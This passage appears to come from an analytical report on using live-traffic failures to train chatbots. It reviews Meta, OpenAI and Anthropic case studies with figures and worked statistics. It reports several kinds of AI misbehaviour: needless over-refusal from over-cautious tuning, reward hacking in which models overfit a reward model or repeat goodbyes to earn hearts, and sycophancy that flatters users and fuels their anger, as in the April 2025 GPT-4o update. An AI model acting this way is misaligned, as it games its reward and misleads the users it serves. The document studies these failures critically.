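| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
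| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

By version 14, knowledge was back to its starting level, but the score on short programming tasks was 30 points lower and still falling. The Llama data in Meta's training mixture evidently didn't protect every ability. However, a character chatbot has little need to program, so the team may not have tried hard to preserve that skill.

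On Meta's internal test conversations, the rate of needless refusals rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, which Meta treats as a case of over-cautious safety tuning, and then fell to 14.6% by version 15. Meta gives two different accounts of the rate on users' own prompts. Its discussion describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%, while its version-by-version results show 48.8% for version 9, 14.9% for version 14 and 20.4% for version 15. Both show an improvement, but the final rates differ by a factor of about four.

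Those results don't include the rate of harmful answers. Meta's safety checks before each release presumably produced such figures, but outsiders can't tell whether the later models refused less because they had learned to recognise harmless requests or because they had become more permissive.

The characters often answered Hindi speakers in English or added translations nobody had asked for. In a fix close to this report's subject, Meta built supervised and DPO datasets from these failures in live traffic, and collected extra preference pairs to correct a reward model that favoured English. On a difficult test set, wrong-language answers fell from 75% to 1.5% and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

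Meta's results by version show a smaller change. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 38% to 14% for Hindi and from 55% to 13% for Hindi in Latin letters. For Spanish, it fell from 42% to 2%, although Meta mentions only Hindi when describing the repair. The new Hindi pairs may have taught the model a general rule about matching the user's language, or some other change may have helped all three. Without a version that lacked the Hindi pairs, nobody can say how much they contributed.

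### Which live conversations to train on

Meta ran a cleaner test on the age of its training prompts. It trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. With live users, the copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports replacing old failure logs after each release. The newer prompts match both the current model's weaknesses and what users currently want to talk about, so either could explain the advantage.

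The team also tried to concentrate on prompts the model handled badly. One way to find them is to have a reward model score several answers to each prompt and pick the prompts with the lowest average. This made role-play and romantic prompts four times too common in the sample, because the reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations whatever their quality.

A simple model shows why this happens and how Meta avoided it. Suppose the score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$ is

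$$s_{ij} = q_{ij} + b_i,$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the answer's quality and $b_i$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt. The average score includes the offset, but the variance between answers to the same prompt does not. A role-play prompt with scores of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 has a low average, yet the model handles it consistently. A prompt with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a higher average, but the model sometimes answers it much worse than it could. Meta therefore gave priority to prompts with high variance.

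Selecting prompts for high variance misses those that get the same bad answer every time, because those answers don't vary. For the company with the medical problem, emergency prompts that always produced advice to see a doctor tomorrow would look easy by this measure. Variance can help choose prompts within a domain, particularly for making pairs from the model's own answers, but the domain's weight has to come from a measured failure rate. Meta doesn't report a live test of the two selection methods.

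Training on live conversations can also pass on a model's old habits. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text given to its reward model, so that emojis couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now removes such patterns from its training prompts. Failure logs need the same cleaning, since the turns before a bad answer often contain milder versions of the same fault.

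### Version 12

Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on prompts from users but 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. When version 12 went live, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

Meta concluded that the model had overfitted the reward model by learning to produce answers that scored well on the kind of conversation used to train the reward model, without becoming more engaging. It adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and preferably near 60%. But version 14, which produced the largest rise in breadth of any version, had a win rate on user prompts of 68.1% by the same measure and 64.0% by a second reward model.

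A gap in win rate between the two sets of prompts seems to be a better warning than a high win rate. Version 12's win rate was 27 points higher on user prompts than on internal ones. The next largest gap in that direction was 11 points, for version 14. There were only eight releases and one failure, so this could be a coincidence. Still, a company that takes its training pairs from live traffic could easily also test on prompts from another source, and check whether a model improves on one set and gets worse on the other.

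Version 12 also needlessly refused slightly less often than version 11 on both kinds of prompt, so a developer who judged it by that measure would have called it an improvement. Engagement is also an incomplete measure, because a user who talks to a character more often may be enjoying it or becoming dependent on it.

### What users' reactions measure

Meta decided against training directly on users' reactions after a small study found four biases. Users tended to rate the answer that followed a clarifying question but not the question itself, so a model trained on ratings learned to give long answers instead of asking questions. They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Ratings reflected the mood of earlier turns as well as the answer itself. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed greatly between uses such as romantic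 role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the rating from the type of request rather than the quality of the answer.

The last of these is a particular problem for sampling weights. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to one in five of the images they rate and to one in twenty of the role-play answers. A company that treated these as failure rates would weight image requests four times as heavily as role-play requests, even if the difference only reflected how the two groups use the button. Meta used reactions as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not as the target of reinforcement learning.

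Another Meta team did optimise for a reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer from the company's general assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples to train a reward model that predicts hearts, and raised the share with a heart to 10%.

This kind of oversampling changes the balance of outcomes, where targeted sampling changes the balance of subjects. It also makes the reward model's probabilities far too high. If $p'$ is the predicted probability after oversampling and $p$ is the probability in live use, then

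$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p'}{1-p'}\cdot\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9},$$

provided that the team drew the examples with and without hearts at random. The last factor is about 1/111, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a live probability of about 0.9%. The order of the answers stays the same, which is all that training needs. But a company that trained a failure classifier on an enriched sample would have to make this correction before using its predictions as failure rates.

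Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the heart predictor had in the reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Hearts in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | baseline |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | +9.7% |
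| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | +28% |

The team assigned users to the three versions at random, so the changed reward caused the additional hearts, not a difference in traffic. The smaller gain has a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many came from the same users.

Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so more hearts didn't mean better answers. Messages that contain "bye" are twice as likely to get one. The share of answers with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

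Unsafe answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points on the safety test, even though the safety reward was still in place. Han and colleagues note that the heart predictor gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal, and that filtering the training data for this hardly helped. But tripling the weight on hearts caused no further rise in unsafe answers. Han and colleagues also don't give the size of the test set, and if each version was tested on 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. The loss of helpfulness is more convincing because it grew with the weight on hearts.

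### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT's main model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

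The GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

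Adding a new reward can reduce an existing reward's influence, even if the existing reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the ratings-based reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer's combined score is 0.13 higher, but if both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer's is 0.05 higher. OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

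Neither this update nor Han and colleagues' experiment changed the sampling weights of a DPO dataset, but they are relevant in one respect, because a DPO mixture also has a fixed total. When a company adds pairs derived from users' ratings, it reduces the influence of the pairs that were keeping some other behaviour in check. Han and colleagues had a separate test for what they were losing, while OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy.

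The checks OpenAI did have were misleading. Offline tests looked good, and users in the small live trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the figures and released it. A live trial that measures only whether users like the model can't reveal a harm that they enjoy.

The sycophancy appeared with the update and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old model, which is good evidence that the update caused it. These events are weak evidence about the thumbs signal's role, because the update contained several changes and OpenAI published no tests of them individually. The recovery also had two causes, since the new system prompt took effect before the old model returned.

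OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by grading its answers to conversations that resembled live traffic and using the grades as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early live trials, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Those trials used a random sample of answers, so they avoid the bias of a failure log. But GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and if the same grader supplied the reward and measured the result, some of the drop may reflect a model trained to satisfy that grader.

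### ChatGPT in sensitive conversations

OpenAI's work on mental health is the best-known example of a developer measuring failures in live traffic, training against them, and measuring again. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated responses. OpenAI doesn't name the training method or say how the training data was composed, so it's unclear whether it used DPO.

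The table shows how much less often the new model gave answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The reductions on the difficult test conversations follow from OpenAI's published pass rates.

| Domain | Live traffic, against the August model | Difficult test conversations, against the August model | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
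| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, so something very likely got better, but they don't all measure the same thing. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which it had replaced two months before the update, so their ratings combine any effect of the October training with that of the earlier change of model. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses.

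The results on difficult conversations probably overstate the improvement in two domains, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models did badly. The tests for these two domains were new, so those models probably included the August model. As with any failure log, some of its bad answers would have been better on a second try, even without new training.

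The live figures are closer to what users experienced, but ChatGPT's safeguards changed at the same time. In early September, OpenAI announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the company had begun testing such a system, which could switch models for a single message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

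Rerouting alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose the default model fails in 10% of sensitive conversations both before and after the update, while the reasoning model fails in 2%. If OpenAI sends 80% of these conversations to the reasoning model, the overall failure rate falls to 3.6%, a reduction of 64%. These figures are invented and assume far more rerouting than a test would involve, but OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to the new model together with "additional safeguards". A developer deciding whether to buy more training data needs to know which of them helped.

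Changes in traffic are another possibility. Futurism reports that Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained that the company had published the current prevalence of mental health issues without comparing it with previous months. Without earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether the conversations in the two measurements were equally difficult.

The addendum gives some information about side effects. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and wrong ones rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in wrong answers is probably larger than chance would produce, but it is small and could have many causes. The addendum includes no measure of over-refusal or of how often the new model treated an ordinary sad remark as a crisis.

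OpenAI reported a partial check of this kind with a later update. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the model can consult in later conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. Because OpenAI could switch the notes on and off, this comparison isolates their effect. A general preference test could still miss a small group of users whose harmless questions now get a worried reply. OpenAI's reported benefits, such as 39% better performance on suicide and self-harm across several conversations, come from difficult internal tests, so they provide little evidence of how the failure rate in live traffic changed.

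### Choosing a domain by its number of failures

Anthropic has described using failure rates by domain to decide what to train on. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company randomly sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of those, people asked for personal advice. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

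Anthropic chose a domain by failure count rather than failure rate. It picked relationships, which made up 12% of the sample and had the most sycophantic conversations, about 1,100. Spirituality would have needed to make up about 8% of the sample to match that number. Anthropic doesn't mention how severe the failures were in each domain, though bad advice about medication might do more harm than bad advice about a partner.

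The team then looked for a cause. Users disputed Claude's answer in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations by only about half a point. Most of the gap between domains must come from something else, such as the one-sided stories people tell about their partners, or from pushback having a much stronger effect in relationship conversations.

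Anthropic built artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave a one-sided account. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The two graded answers could serve as a preference pair, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it used DPO.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Anthropic measured this with conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation as if the earlier answers were its own, which is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what came before. The test doesn't measure the rate of sycophancy in ordinary traffic, and it may favour the new model because Anthropic chose conversations in which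 earlier models had failed.

Sycophancy also fell in the other domains. The training on relationships may have generalised, or Opus 4.7 may have been less sycophantic for unrelated reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new data contributed, because it had no version of the model trained without that data.

### Separating the model from other changes

Some simple accounting helps with comparisons of this kind. Divide the conversations in a domain into types, such as acute crises and milder distress. Let $p_j$ be the share of type $j$ before the update and $f_j$ its failure rate, and let $p'_j$ and $f'_j$ be the same quantities afterwards. The change in the domain's failure rate is

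$$\sum_j p'_j f'_j - \sum_j p_j f_j = \sum_j p'_j\,(f'_j - f_j) + \sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,f_j.$$

The first sum on the right is the change in how well the product handles each type, and the second is the change in traffic. Suppose the product fails in 10% of acute crises and 1% of milder cases, both before and after. If acute crises fall from 80% of the domain to 20%, the failure rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, a 66% reduction that comes entirely from the second sum. A more sensitive classifier that brings many milder conversations into the domain has the same effect, even if the users haven't changed.

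A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the rates for each type, or by weighting the new rates by the old shares. It can also keep the traffic fixed by replaying the same stored conversations through both models, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations.

Developers need a different check for changes in the grader. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools for sensitive conversations will evolve, so later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A developer can keep a sample of old answers and regrade them with the new grader. If the failure rate on those same answers drops from 10% to 6%, the new grader is more lenient.

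Keeping an old reward model isn't always safe. Meta trained one on data up to September 2024. On comparisons from interactive chats, it agreed with annotators 61% of the time in its last batch of data, but only 50–51% of the time in the next three batches, no better than guessing. Meta had changed its instructions to annotators as little as possible, so the conversations or the models' answers had probably become different from those in the reward model's training data.

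The effects of safeguards such as rerouting are the hardest to separate from the effect of training. Rerouting removes the conversations that the system classifies as most sensitive, so the default model gets an easier set and appears to improve, even if the developer counts only that model's answers. To measure the effect of training, the developer has to run the old and new models on the same conversations with rerouting switched off, which is safe only with stored conversations.

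Outsiders can't run these checks, but they can compare a targeted domain with others. OpenAI's addendum gives results for nine categories of harmful content unrelated to mental health. The average rate of unsafe answers in those categories fell from 19.6% to 14.6% (about a quarter), while the average for the two self-harm tests fell from 16.1% to 8.9% (45%). If the self-harm rate had fallen by the same proportion as the others, it would have ended at about 12%. The extra reduction suggests that the targeted work had an effect, but because the other categories also improved, a simple before-and-after comparison probably overstates that effect.

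Even this comparison is flawed, because OpenAI had planned work on some of the other categories. In August, it said it would work particularly on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. By October, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by 58% on the sexual content tests but by only 5% on the hate speech tests.
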